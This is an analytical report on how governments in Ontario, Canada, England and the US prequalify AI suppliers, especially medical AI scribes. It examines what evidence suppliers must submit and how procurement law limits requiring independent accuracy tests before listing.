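# Prequalification Lists as a Safety Check on AI Bought by Governments

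## How prequalification works and why it can become a safety check

A prequalification list names suppliers or products that a government body has approved in advance so that public buyers can purchase more quickly. Governments keep such lists mostly for ordinary goods and services. For example, the catalogue of Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's central purchasing agency, includes bread, snowmobiles, courier services and translation (*Enterprise-wide Vendor of Record (VOR) Arrangements and Volume Licensing Agreements (VLAs)*). Since April 2025, it has also included a list for AI scribes, software that records a conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the medical note.

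Prequalification lists exist to save money and effort. One agency screens suppliers and negotiates prices so that other public bodies don't have to. This is harmless for goods like bread, which any buyer can judge on delivery, but a small clinic cannot judge medical software that way. If no regulator has examined the software either, approval for the list may be the only check anyone other than the supplier makes before the software reaches patients, so the list works as a safety check whether or not it was designed as one.

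### The two-step purchase

In Ontario, the first step is an open competition. Supply Ontario posts a request for bids on the province's tendering website, setting out what suppliers must offer and how evaluators will score their bids. According to Supply Ontario's *Become a vendor*, some requirements are mandatory and others desirable, and each scored area has a weight. A team that usually includes procurement officers and future users scores the bids. Suppliers that meet the requirements sign a master agreement with the government and become vendors of record.

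In the second step, called a second-stage purchase, a hospital, clinic or department picks a supplier from the list and signs up. The list saves a ministry considerable work, because without one it must hold an open competition for any goods worth C$30,300 or more and for every consulting job, whatever its value.

How much scrutiny the second step adds varies a great deal. Infrastructure Ontario, another provincial agency, keeps lists of builders, engineers and architects. Under its *Real Estate* guidance, the agency first assesses a firm's general qualifications and capabilities, then invites listed firms, chosen at random, to bid for a specific job. It can tailor the scoring to that job, so a listed builder still has to show that it is suited to the particular building.

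A family doctor who wants a scribe goes through a much lighter process. Supply Ontario's page for the scribe list, officially called *Tender-20123*, has supplier profiles, a document comparing their features and a link to an online form. Clinics start instead at a website run by OntarioMD, an organisation that helps the province's doctors adopt digital tools. This process does not require the doctor to try the product on hard cases or to see test results. The two-step design assumes that the agency checks what is common to all buyers and that each buyer checks the rest, so when the second step is only a form and a signature, nobody checks what the agency left out.

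### The kinds of list

Vendor of record arrangements are one of several forms of prequalification. Supply Ontario defines them as arrangements that let one or more suppliers provide goods or services for a defined period, with defined terms and pricing. The nearest British equivalent is the framework, which the UK government's *Guidance on Frameworks* describes as a contract between a public body and one or more suppliers that provides for the award of later contracts, known as call-off contracts. A buyer can often order directly from a listed supplier or ask the listed suppliers to compete for the order.

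A source list commits the government to less. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the federal purchasing department, built one for AI around three broad categories: insights and predictive modelling, machine interactions, and cognitive automation. The department's *Artificial intelligence source list* records 87 responses and 74 prequalified suppliers, a pass rate of 85 percent. The department published the list on 15 January 2019. Six weeks later, the first project to use it, a platform for evaluating regulations, went out to bidders in a separate solicitation.

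Britain's dynamic market is also a list that doesn't guarantee suppliers a contract. Under the UK government's *Guidance: Dynamic Markets* (updated in July 2026), suppliers qualify to take part in future competitions, and the conditions for joining assess their legal and financial capacity or their technical ability to perform contracts. Because these conditions apply to the company, a solvent, insured firm with good engineers could still sell an AI scribe that gets drug names wrong.

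A self-certified registry does no more than list suppliers that have declared, with supporting evidence, that they meet set criteria. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, keeps one for AI scribes, which it calls ambient voice technology. Its *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers in October 2026.

The forms differ on price and on whether a new supplier can get in after the list has opened.

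| Kind of list | Are prices set in advance? | Can suppliers join later? |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of record arrangement (Ontario) | Yes, for a fixed period | When the agency opens another intake |
| Source list (Canadian federal government) | No, each project has its own solicitation | Yes, when the department refreshes the list |
| Closed framework (UK) | The framework sets the terms, but suppliers may still compete for an order | No |
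| Open framework (UK) | As for a closed framework | Yes, at each reopening |
| Dynamic market (UK) | No, every contract goes to competition | Yes, at any time |
| Self-certified registry (NHS England) | No, each NHS organisation buys for itself | Yes, at any time since February 2026 |

The last column matters more for AI than for bread. A closed framework usually lasts four years, according to *Buy through framework agreements* from GCA, the UK's central purchasing agency. An open one can run for eight if it reopens at least once in the first three years and once in the following five. AI scribe suppliers come and go faster than that. Ontario's list launched with 20 suppliers. Aird & Berlis counted 18 in early 2026 in *The Rise of AI Scribes*, with a second intake under way, and there were 29 by the middle of the year. Ontario's arrangement lasts until April 2028, with an option for one more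 year.

A list's legal form does not settle whether buyers must use it. A British authority that chooses to buy under a dynamic market must turn away any supplier that is not a member, though it must first consider a late application. Ontario's scribe list is optional for everyone outside the provincial ministries, so a clinic may buy an unlisted product. Funding can make an optional list hard to refuse. Canada Health Infoway, a national digital health body, offered primary care clinicians up to 10,000 fully funded one-year scribe licences, but only from suppliers it had prequalified. More than 10,000 clinicians registered within two weeks, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), the record of an expert meeting on health AI in Canada. Most provinces and territories let clinicians choose among the listed products, but Nova Scotia picked a single supplier for the whole province.

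Ontario attached no funding to its own list at the launch. What it offered doctors was a discount and reassurance.

### What an AI scribe does

Doctors have used dictation software for years to turn speech into text. According to OntarioMD's *AI scribes*, an AI scribe goes further by extracting content from the conversation it has transcribed and putting it into the right fields of the patient's electronic medical record. Some products can also set reminders, or order tests and prescriptions, on a spoken command.

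In a typical visit, the clinician starts the recording with the patient's consent. The software separates the speakers, filters out background noise and produces a transcript, which Ontario requires within 30 seconds. The software then condenses the transcript into a structured note or a referral letter. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and transfers it to the record.

Errors can enter at each stage. The software may mishear a word, leave out something the patient said, or add a finding that nobody mentioned, and the note will read just as smoothly. Evaluators in Ontario's procurement saw all three kinds of error, including notes that named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. The clinician's review is supposed to catch such mistakes, but it may be rushed because it happens at the end of an appointment and the product's main appeal is that it saves time on notes.

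In an OntarioMD study of 150 primary care providers that ended in June 2024, participating family doctors reported spending 70 to 90 percent less time on paperwork with AI scribes. These are the doctors' own estimates, and a doctor who enjoys a tool may well overestimate the time it saves. Clinicians adopted scribes very quickly, and Infoway's programme alone had supported more than 11.5 million patient encounters by June 2026. Most of the evidence about AI on prequalification lists concerns scribes, partly because of this rapid adoption and partly because Ontario's auditor examined how the province chose them.

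### How "approved" comes to mean "safe"

To test an AI scribe properly, a three-doctor clinic would need recordings of realistic consultations in its patients' accents, and someone with clinical training to compare every draft note with what people said. To judge security, it would need someone able to read a technical audit. Few clinics have any of this. The help available to them is mostly legal. In *AI Scribe Guidance Tips*, for example, the Ontario Medical Association gives its members a list of things to watch for and offers to review any AI contract they send in. A lawyer reviewing the contract can spot a bad clause but can't tell whether the scribe leaves mental health symptoms out of its notes.

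The clinic also cannot assume that a regulator has already reviewed the product. One participant at the C.D. Howe Institute's meeting noted that AI scribes generally fall outside the medical device framework of Health Canada, the federal health regulator. The position in England is less clear-cut. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* says that health organisations should check for device certification "where applicable" and that they remain responsible for safe use.

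Ontario's doctors heard a good deal about the province's list of AI scribe vendors. Supply Ontario announced the arrangement on 3 June 2025 in *Enhancing Patient Care* (2025), offering "approved" suppliers and products that met provincial requirements for clinical functions, data security and privacy. Two days later, the trade publication Canadian Healthcare Network ran the headline *Ontario clinicians get help navigating AI scribes with new government-vetted vendor list* (2025). OntarioMD's chief medical officer, Chandi Chandrasena, told colleagues in the *June 2025 eTips Newsletter* (2025) that the province had set up the programme to make adopting a scribe "easier and safer". The newsletter also listed "pre-vetted vendors" and "vetted contracts minimizing exposure to risk" among the reasons to join.

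Later that month, Chandrasena made the strongest claim for the screening. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI scribe Vendor of Record (VOR) program created for Ontario doctors* (2025) quotes her describing the list as a curated selection rather than just a directory, and saying that doctors had helped develop every criterion, including documentation accuracy. By February 2026 the wording was firmer. In *Ontario AI Scribe Program* (2026), Supply Ontario invited clinicians to use "a safe, secure, and vetted tool".

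The first of these statements means less than the last. A product can count as meeting a requirement because its supplier signed a form saying so, which is called self-attestation, but a busy doctor takes "vetted" to mean that somebody checked. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) reported that the first stage of the competition consisted of self-attestation and that evaluators relied mainly on suppliers' word for security and privacy. The evaluators did examine sample notes, but the suppliers had generated these themselves, out of the evaluators' sight. The notes of all 20 approved suppliers contained errors. Ontario therefore approved products with known mistakes in their main output, and nothing in the public assurances would have led a doctor to suspect this.

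OntarioMD's newsletter also strengthened the impression. It told doctors who asked why their current scribe was missing from the list that the supplier either had not applied or had not met the requirements. This was accurate, but a doctor can't tell which reason applies, and a supplier that never applied may sell a better product than one that did. Doctors would naturally conclude that a listed scribe has passed a test that the unlisted one would fail.

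The province can fairly reply that nobody had to use the list, that OntarioMD told doctors in its guidance to check every note, and that an unscreened market has its own dangers. The Auditor General describes a breach at an Ontario hospital in September 2024, before the list existed, in which an unapproved transcription tool recorded patient information discussed at a meeting and sent the notes to current and former staff. A list that steers clinicians away from such tools does some good even if its screening is weak.

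Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use AI scribes and study health technology, agree in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that doctors may do their own checking or do without a scribe. But they argue that the process still matters because of what physicians were told about it. Their point is the stronger one, because reviewing a note protects against only some failures. A careful doctor can notice a wrong drug in a note but can't tell from it whether the supplier keeps the recording in Canada. Ontario's evaluators accepted the supplier's confirmation on that question without evidence, although doctors had been offered the list so that they would not have to investigate such things themselves.

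Other public bodies have stated more explicitly who is responsible, though this does not always settle how people read a listing. Infoway's website describes "trusted vendors" chosen through a rigorous national process, but under its disclaimer, clinicians must do their own due diligence and bear all the risks of the scribe they select. Infoway's screening was more demanding than Ontario's in one respect, because its advisers took part in live demonstrations, which Ontario did not require. NHS England writes at the top of its registry that all assurance "sits with your local NHS organisation, not NHS England". One listed supplier nevertheless titled a blog post about the registry *AVT Registry means safer AI in primary care*.

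Suppliers have good reason to present a listing as a sign that their product is safe, and a clinic that can't test the product has good reason to believe them. Better disclaimers are unlikely to change that while the clinic has nothing else to go on. A more useful question is what a government would have to require of suppliers, before listing them and for as long as they stay listed, for a doctor to be right in reading "approved" as "safe".

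## What AI suppliers must submit to be listed

A government body that screens AI suppliers can examine the company, the documents the company sends in, or the product itself. Only examining the product would show a doctor how often an AI scribe gets a note wrong. NHS England's registry relies mostly on documents, and Canada's federal list relies mostly on companies' track records. The United States vets suppliers commercially in one programme and tests their security in another. The published requirements of these schemes don't call for anyone but the supplier to measure accuracy before listing.

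### NHS England's registry

NHS England's registry of AI scribes opened on 16 January 2026 with 19 suppliers (NHS England, *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care*, 2026) and had 30 by October. Local NHS bodies have reason to use it quickly, because the health service's planning framework directs them to deploy the technology "at pace" (NHS England, *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*).

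Suppliers apply through an online tender portal. The steps appear in NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2026), the notice that reopened applications in February. Each supplier answers a set of questions on the portal and uploads:

- an indicative price list
- a form on how the product connects to electronic patient records
- links to demonstration videos
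- a "performance and monitoring response" on compatibility, model accuracy and control, boundaries and bias
- material explaining to buyers how the product works
- evidence of benefit in the NHS, such as case studies or reports
- a completed DTAC assessment with its certificates
- proof of registration as a Class I medical device
- documents on post-market surveillance, meaning how the supplier watches for safety problems after the product is in use
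- a declaration on capability, functionality and performance, signed by an authorised officer

The National Commercial and Procurement Hub, which manages the list for NHS England, reviews each application within two weeks. It checks that the submission is complete, tells the supplier about errors or missing documents, and comments on the videos in a letter and a follow-up call. Suppliers that fall short may resubmit. Successful suppliers join the registry, and the hub keeps their documents in a library for NHS buyers.

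A supplier's officer signs a form about performance, and the hub checks that the form has been submitted. NHS England describes its role as "preliminary completion checks" and says it endorses none of the suppliers. The February notice gives no error rate above which the hub would reject a product.

Suppliers directly address accuracy only in the performance and monitoring response, which they write themselves. The notice does not require them to test their scribes on the same recordings. One company's 98 percent accuracy might therefore come from clear speech in a quiet room and another's 93 percent from a crowded emergency department, and a buyer comparing the two could easily pick the worse product.

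The videos come closest to an examination of the product. Each one shows a single capability and may last no more than three minutes. The notice names twelve capabilities, from capturing speech to filling in referral templates, so a supplier that filmed them all would give the hub at most 36 minutes to watch. The supplier records the videos in advance and chooses the consultation, the speakers and the take. A video can show that a feature exists and roughly how it looks to a clinician, but not how often it fails. A scribe that dropped a drug allergy from one note in fifty could look perfect in three minutes of film. Buyers may still rely on the videos, since NHS England expects them to "form the basis of the collateral shared with NHS Buyers".

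The evidence of benefit is weak in a different way, because it tends to measure time. Suppliers must show results from the care setting they propose to serve, which is sensible, but they can choose their own case studies. The most prominent study of the technology in the NHS, led by Great Ormond Street Hospital's innovation unit, is typical of this evidence. It followed more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine London sites. Clinicians who used the scribe spent 23.5 percent more time interacting directly with patients, appointments were 8.2 percent shorter, and emergency departments saw 13.4 percent more patients per shift. NHS England reported these results when it launched the registry, and none of them is an error rate. The study also covered only one tool, so it provides little evidence about the other products on a list of 30.

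NHS England's launch announcement said the technology "accurately" generates transcriptions and summaries. As late as November 2026, Health Innovation West Midlands, a regional body that helps the NHS adopt new tools, described the technology's effect on cost and safety as "still not well understood" on its programme page, *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)*.

#### DTAC and Class I registration

DTAC, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, is the NHS's standard questionnaire for health software. It covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, the product's ability to exchange data with other systems, and usability. The supplier fills it in and attaches evidence. Some of this evidence comes from outsiders, such as the summary of a penetration test, in which security specialists try to break into the system. No national body issues a DTAC certificate, and the organisation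 buying the product is supposed to judge the answers.

The clinical safety part is the most relevant to a scribe. The supplier must follow an NHS standard for managing clinical risk and appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in that work. The officer approves a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how serious it would be and what the supplier has done about it. A competent log for a scribe would include "note names the wrong drug", and would probably give the clinician's review as the main safeguard. A buyer can tell from the log that the supplier has considered this error, but not how often it happens.

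Class I is the lowest risk class for medical devices in the UK. The manufacturer decides that its product belongs in the class, prepares technical documentation, signs a declaration that the product meets the legal requirements and registers it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator. No outside body examines the product first unless the product is sterile or has a measuring function. In higher classes, an independent organisation must assess the manufacturer's evidence before sale. NHS England's notice once calls the requirement "class 1 Medical Device Accreditation", which wrongly suggests an outside examination. GMJ News' *UK Regulator Clarifies Classification Rules for Voice-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reported that the MHRA has issued guidance on which class a scribe belongs in.

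#### Who does the checking

This leaves the real assessment to the local NHS body, as NHS England intends. A large buyer can carry out that assessment itself. *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care* (Robinson, 2026) describes how NHS England's Midlands region ran its own procurement and chose one company, Heidi Health, for 1,239 general practices and 15 hospital and community trusts. A trust in Dudley had already tried the technology. Ravinder Sahota, the trust's chief information officer, said the work on clinical safety, costs and evidence had already been done, which spared other trusts from repeating it.

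The work in Dudley and the regional competition set Heidi apart, since the national registry also lists 29 others. Even here, the published results are about speed. A rheumatology service cut its backlog of patient letters from six months to 14 days, and an emergency care unit cut documentation time by 80 percent.

A single practice that buys for itself gets the same library of documents but lacks the staff to do that work. In May 2026, four months after the registry opened, NHS England was still planning the templates that would help, including example hazard logs and safety cases, and guidance on evaluation and monitoring. It expected to publish them during 2026 and 2027.

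### Canada's AI Source List

Canada's federal list covers any kind of AI a department might want, from predictive modelling to process automation. No single test could suit all of it, so Public Services and Procurement Canada instead asked whether each supplier had done this sort of work before.

According to the OECD, the 74 suppliers that qualified in the first round, in 2018, had to convince an interdisciplinary panel that they were competent in AI ethics, could implement AI and had access to talent. The Government of Canada's *AI-IA Artificial Intelligence Source List* describes the main criterion, M1, in the department's answers to suppliers' questions, published in January 2020 for a new intake. A supplier had to show that it had successfully delivered AI products, solutions or services in at least one of the list's three areas within the past three years, as a prime contractor or a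 subcontractor. It had to describe each project's scope, complexity, results and outcomes, and provide at least one reference.

The department applied this rule strictly. When one supplier asked whether three finished milestones of a year-long project could count as three projects, officials said no. They also would not accept an unfinished project that had already produced results.

The number of projects determined how much work a company could win. BrainStation's *Government of Canada Launches AI Supplier Framework* reported at the launch that a company needed one project for Band 1, three for Band 2 and five for Band 3, with ceilings of C$500,000, C$4 million and C$9 million respectively. The Government of Canada's *List of interested Artificial Intelligence (AI) suppliers* now lists ceilings of C$1 million for Band 1 and C$37.5 million for Band 3, with Band 2 unchanged.

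Suppliers could mention accuracy when describing a project's results, but M1 didn't require it. The closest requirement in the original invitation was the one on ethics. BrainStation quotes a passage asking suppliers to show experience in "applying frameworks, methods, guidelines or assessment tools to test datasets and outcomes". A company could meet this by showing that it had tested earlier systems, regardless of the results.

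#### The 2026 invitation

The department moved the list to a new tendering platform and issued another invitation, whose public notice closed on 30 September 2026. The Government of Canada's *Invitation to Qualify to Artificial Intelligence Source List* says this was not the deadline for suppliers' responses. Suppliers must meet "all of the mandatory criteria", but the department put those criteria in a separate document for bidders, so a department or a citizen can't tell from the notice alone whether any of them concern measured accuracy.

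It would be surprising if the list now required suppliers to submit an accuracy figure. None of the earlier criteria that officials explained in public, or that the OECD and BrainStation described, required one. The department also describes the list's purpose in the same words as the Government of Canada's 2018 notice, *AI-IA Invitation to Qualify for Artificial Intelligence Source List*.

There is a good argument for Canada's practice of listing companies, since many of them build systems to order and there is no finished product to test at the time of listing. By October 2026 the list had about 245 entries, including consultancies, software makers and a university. Each department describes what it needs in a later competition among listed suppliers, and can ask for a trial then. Public Services and Procurement Canada names nine departments that have bought this way, including Health Canada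 and the immigration department. Whether anyone tests the product depends on how well each department writes its requirements.

The list also carries a voluntary ethics pledge that is not legally binding. Suppliers who make it promise to ask their government clients for the results of the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, so that they can reduce the system's risks. Federal departments must complete this questionnaire, which scores the risk of an automated decision system, before they put the system into use. The government states that it will ignore the pledge when awarding contracts, and fewer than a third of the listed suppliers have made it.

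Companies describe their listing in grander terms. CSM (2025), an Indian technology firm, announced that qualification "confirms CSM's compliance with Canada's stringent technical and procurement standards". In 2026 WSI, a network of marketing and AI consultants, said its listing should give business leaders more confidence in how it governs and reviews its AI work. WSI is in Band 1, which in the earlier rounds required one finished project and a reference.

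### United States: schedules and FedRAMP

US federal agencies buy much of their commercial software through the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts negotiated in advance by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. An AI company that wants its own schedule contract registers as a federal contractor and sends GSA an offer. The offer normally includes two years of financial statements, an account of the company's experience and quality control, references from past customers, and a price list with evidence that the prices are fair. Younger companies can offer other evidence instead of the two-year history. The supplier also states where its products come from, because trade law excludes goods from some countries, including China. A contracting officer negotiates prices and terms, and the contract can run for up to 20 years.

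Many software makers skip this process and sell through a reseller that already has a contract. The reseller gets a letter in which the maker confirms it will supply the product, then adds the product to its catalogue. In that case GSA has examined the reseller's finances and past performance, and the company that built the AI may never have made an offer of its own.

In August 2025 GSA also worked directly with the largest developers to add several of their assistants to the schedule, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. It negotiated government-wide discounts, and OpenAI charged each agency $1 for the first year. The deals set who could buy and at what price, but left testing to the agencies. In April 2025 the White House budget office had told agencies to test AI before deploying it for "high-impact" uses, which include many medical ones.

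The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the check that most resembles a product test. It sets security requirements for cloud services that handle federal data. A product can be on a schedule without FedRAMP authorisation, but an agency that wants to put government data into a product is generally expected to choose one that has it.

On the traditional route, the supplier first writes a security plan explaining how its service meets a set of controls from a catalogue kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. The moderate level, which suits most government data, has 323 controls, covering matters such as who can log in, how the service encrypts data, what it records and how staff respond to a breach. The supplier then hires an accredited assessor, who inspects the system, scans it for vulnerabilities and tries to break in.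 A federal agency reviews the findings and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. After that, the supplier scans its systems regularly and is reassessed each year. A newer route, FedRAMP 20x, began in 2025 and replaces much of the written documentation with automated checks of security settings.

FedRAMP authorisation is demanding compared with the other schemes, because someone other than the supplier tests the actual service and keeps testing it. The tests cover whether outsiders can read, alter or block the data. An assessor examining an AI scribe would check whether a stranger could open a patient's note, but no control would lead them to compare the note with what the patient said. A scribe that invented symptoms could therefore hold authorisation at the highest level if it met the security requirements.

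Through FedRAMP, the US government has for more than a decade made outside security testing a condition of selling it cloud services. That weakens one excuse for light screening, which is that governments can't require such tests. But authorisation has often taken more than a year and cost suppliers hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a small scribe company might not survive.

### Security and privacy documents

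Public buyers also ask for documents that suppliers already have for other customers. These are better evidence than the unsupported assurances on security and privacy that Ontario's evaluators largely accepted, but each covers less than its name suggests.

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's internal controls, written against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only security is compulsory, and the company chooses which of the others to include. A Type 1 report covers how the controls are designed on a given date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, usually between three and twelve months. A buyer should therefore check the report's type and which criteria it covers. The processing integrity criteria concern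 whether a system handles data completely and as intended. For an AI tool that turns recordings into patient notes, an auditor might confirm that every recording produces a note in the right patient's file without checking whether the note is true.

An ISO 27001 certificate shows that an outside certification body has audited how an organisation manages information security, including how it identifies risks, who is responsible for them and which safeguards it has chosen. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly surveillance audits in between. It applies only to the part of the organisation named in its scope statement, which might cover the head office and its email system but not the AI product, so the scope statement matters as much as the certificate.

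A threat and risk assessment sets out how an attack or an accident could expose or disrupt a system, how likely each event is, which safeguards exist and what risk remains. A privacy impact assessment describes how personal information is handled from collection to deletion, including who can see it, where the supplier stores it and which law permits each use. In Britain it is called a data protection impact assessment, and NHS England offers buyers a template for one. For an AI scribe, a good privacy assessment would show whether the company keeps recordings, sends them abroad or trains its models on them. Because the supplier often writes the assessment or pays a consultant to write it, somebody on the buyer's side has to read it critically.

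The table sets the schemes against the evidence they demand. The Canadian row reflects the 2018 and 2020 intakes.

| Scheme | Evidence about the company | Documents | Examination of the product | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS England's registry | Experience of supplying scribes in healthcare; a signed declaration | DTAC, Class I registration, post-market surveillance; the hub checks that they are complete | Videos made by the supplier, up to three minutes per capability | The supplier's own account |
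| Canada's AI Source List | One, three or five finished AI projects, with references | Examples of ethical practice in AI | None at listing; departments may test in later competitions | None required |
| US Multiple Award Schedule | Financial statements, experience, past performance | Price list, country of origin | None by GSA | None required |
| FedRAMP | Security staffing and procedures | Security plan and an outside assessor's report | Security testing by an outside assessor, repeated each year | None required |

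## What procurement law lets a list demand

Procurement law partly explains why none of these schemes demands outside evidence of accuracy. The law separates questions about a company from questions about what it sells, and admission to a list usually depends on the company. An agency that wants to test AI before listing it has to work out whether the test assesses the company or the product. This is easy for some lists, but for others a rejected supplier would have a reasonable case against the agency.

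### Conditions on suppliers and requirements on products

A condition on the supplier concerns its capacity to do the work, such as sound finances, insurance, qualified staff or experience of similar contracts. A requirement on the product concerns what the buyer will receive, such as "The scribe must produce a transcript within 30 seconds" or "no more than three notes in 300 may name the wrong drug". Buyers use supplier conditions to decide who may compete, and they apply product requirements to the bids, either as a pass-or-fail specification or as a criterion that earns points.

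Lists tend to assess the company more than its product, partly because of timing. An agency can check a firm's accounts before any hospital has decided what to buy, but it can't judge whether a product meets a need that nobody has described yet.

The legal form of the list also affects what an agency may examine. Joining an Ontario vendor of record arrangement or a British framework is a contract award, so the agency may examine the product as closely as in any other competition. Joining a British dynamic market is not a contract award. There is no bid to examine yet, and the rules mostly limit the agency to examining the company.

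### The WTO agreement

The broadest of these rules are in the WTO's *Revised Agreement on Government Procurement (Revised GPA)* (2012), whose parties include Canada, the EU, the UK and the United States. It covers only the public bodies, goods and services listed in each party's annexes, and only contracts above set values.

Article VIII limits conditions for participation to those "essential" to ensure that a supplier has the legal, financial, commercial and technical capacity for the contract. Article IX lets a public body keep a "multi-use list" of suppliers that meet such conditions, meaning a list it intends to use more than once. Suppliers may apply at any time, and the body must add all qualified suppliers within a reasonably short time.

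Products come under Article X, on technical specifications. WTO Plurilaterals' *Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA)* reproduces the definition, which covers a product's "quality, performance, safety and dimensions". The agreement gives preference to specifications that describe performance over those that describe design. This suits AI well, because a buyer can set a maximum error rate without specifying which model produces the notes. Article X also allows official testing, as long as the procedure doesn't create unnecessary obstacles to trade.

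An accuracy test therefore fits easily into a specification for a particular purchase. As a condition for joining a multi-use list, the test would have to count as proof of technical ability. Supporters could argue that a company whose scribe keeps inventing symptoms lacks the ability to supply a safe one. A rejected supplier would answer that the agency had tested only one version of one product, and that a test is hard to call "essential" for admission when each buyer can run it later. The agreement also has an exception for measures necessary to protect human health, but an agency would have to show that testing at admission was necessary and was not a disguised trade barrier.

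### The EU directive

EU law sets clearer limits. Under Article 58 of *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), selection criteria may relate only to a supplier's suitability to pursue its profession, its economic and financial standing, and its technical and professional ability. They must also be proportionate to the contract.

The leading case on the boundary is *Lianakis*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2008 under an earlier directive. The Greek town of Alexandroupolis had scored bids for a land survey and town plan on the firms' past experience, their staff and equipment, and their ability to meet the deadline. The court held that these criteria assessed the bidders, so the town couldn't use them to decide whose bid was best. The case didn't concern product tests at selection. But the court reasoned that selecting suppliers and awarding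 contracts are distinct operations under different rules, and a scribe company rejected for its product's error rate would surely rely on that reasoning. Later law relaxed the rule slightly by letting buyers score the particular staff who will do the work.

The EU equivalent of a dynamic market is the dynamic purchasing system, an electronic list for commonly available goods and services. Suppliers can join throughout its life, and the buyer must admit everyone who meets the selection criteria. Under the 2004 directive, a supplier also had to submit an indicative bid that met the specification before it could join. Lawmakers removed that step in 2014 because it was one of the system's main burdens. The EU has therefore already tried and dropped a product check at admission, although the old check was only a comparison of documents.

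At the purchase itself, Article 44 of the directive lets buyers demand a test report or certificate from an accredited body as proof that a product meets the specification or the award criteria. A buyer that names one laboratory must accept reports from equivalent ones. If a supplier couldn't get a report in time through no fault of its own, the buyer must consider other proof, such as the manufacturer's technical file. Buyers couldn't use this article for scribes until a laboratory was accredited to test them.

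Two judgments strengthen the buyer's position. In *EVN and Wienstrom* (2003), the court ruled that an Austrian authority had acted unlawfully by giving 45 percent of the marks for renewable electricity it could not verify. The directive now requires buyers to set award criteria that let them verify bidders' claims, and to check those claims when in doubt. An EU buyer that awarded points for accuracy on the supplier's word alone would be in a weak legal position. In *Montte* (2018), the court accepted that a buyer may set a minimum score for technical quality and reject any bid below it, whatever its price.

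#### The 2026 reform

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing this directive and two others with a single regulation that would apply directly in every member state. Instead of using the dynamic purchasing system, buyers would form a pool of suppliers for recurring purchases and invite them to bid on each contract, according to *From three Directives to one Regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. If too many suppliers came forward, the buyer would choose among them at random.

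The proposal would make it easier for young companies to qualify. Buyers could require turnover of no more than half the contract's value, down from the usual limit of twice the value, and could rarely require earlier public-sector work. Quality would normally have to count for at least 30 percent of the score. Quality criteria can include technical characteristics and functional merits, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. These changes would shift attention from the company's record to the product, but only at each purchase, not on entry to the pool. A separate innovation procedure would build testing and validation into the purchase, but it is meant for solutions not yet on the market, which rules out most scribes.

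Ministers debated the proposal on 3 December 2026 (Council of the EU, *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)*, 2026). Adoption is unlikely before late 2027, according to Jones Day's *Commission proposes EU Public Procurement Act* (2026). The new rules would not apply until two years after entering into force, so the 2014 directive will probably govern purchases until late 2029.

### The UK Procurement Act

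The Procurement Act 2023 replaced Britain's version of the EU rules in February 2025. It requires the conditions for joining a dynamic market to be a proportionate way of checking members' capacity and technical ability. To judge whether they are proportionate, the authority must consider the nature, complexity and cost of the contracts.

The Act leaves more room than the EU directive because it has no closed list of ways to prove technical ability. An authority may ask for evidence that someone other than the supplier can verify, such as the results of an independent test. It could also justify requiring a test by pointing to the nature of the contracts, since errors in medical notes can injure patients. No court has settled whether a product's error rate counts as the supplier's "technical ability", so an authority that required such a test would be taking some risk.

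An authority would also have to plan ahead, because it can't change a dynamic market's membership conditions while the market is running. If AI scribes turned out to be making a new kind of mistake, it couldn't add an accuracy test to those conditions. It would have to set up a new market or put the test into each purchase, where the Act allows any clear, proportionate criterion related to what the authority is buying.

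The table compares the position for each kind of list.

| Kind of list | Can it require an independent accuracy test before admission? | Must it accept equivalent evidence? | What protects small firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO multi-use list | Only if the test is essential to show technical ability | No explicit rule on test reports, but insisting on one laboratory could be an unnecessary obstacle | Conditions must be essential |
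| EU dynamic purchasing system | Doubtful | Yes, for certificates and test reports | Conditions must be proportionate, and joining is free |
| UK dynamic market | Arguably yes | Yes, for standards and qualifications | Conditions must be proportionate, joining is free, and buyers must consider barriers to small firms |
| Framework or vendor of record arrangement | Yes, as a product requirement in the competition | Depends on the local rules; under the EU directive, yes | Requirements must be proportionate in the EU and UK |

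### A worked example

Suppose an agency has 300 recordings of realistic consultations that no supplier has heard. Each AI scribe must turn them into notes, and the agency's clinicians compare every note with its recording. A scribe fails if more than three of its notes name the wrong drug.

In a framework or vendor of record competition, an agency can require bidders to pass a test, provided it announces the test and the pass mark in advance and treats every bidder alike. Ontario could have set such a test using its own recordings. Its evaluators were already examining sample notes, so the legal distinction between companies and products did not prevent the province from doing so.

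The same requirement is legally doubtful for an EU dynamic purchasing system, because "no more than three wrong drugs" describes a product rather than the company selling it. The agency might rewrite it as evidence of technical ability. The directive's annex on proof of ability mentions samples and certificates from recognised institutes for products to be supplied. But a scribe that clinics rent over the internet may count as a service, and then that part of the annex wouldn't help. Asking whether the company has a sound process for testing its own notes would be legally safer, but a doctor would learn much less from the answer.

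An EU buyer must also assess each application to join within ten working days, or fifteen where it can justify the delay. If a clinician needs ten minutes to check each note, 300 notes take 50 hours. This is manageable for one late applicant but not for a dozen arriving together. The buyer can take longer over the first batch if it holds off inviting bids.

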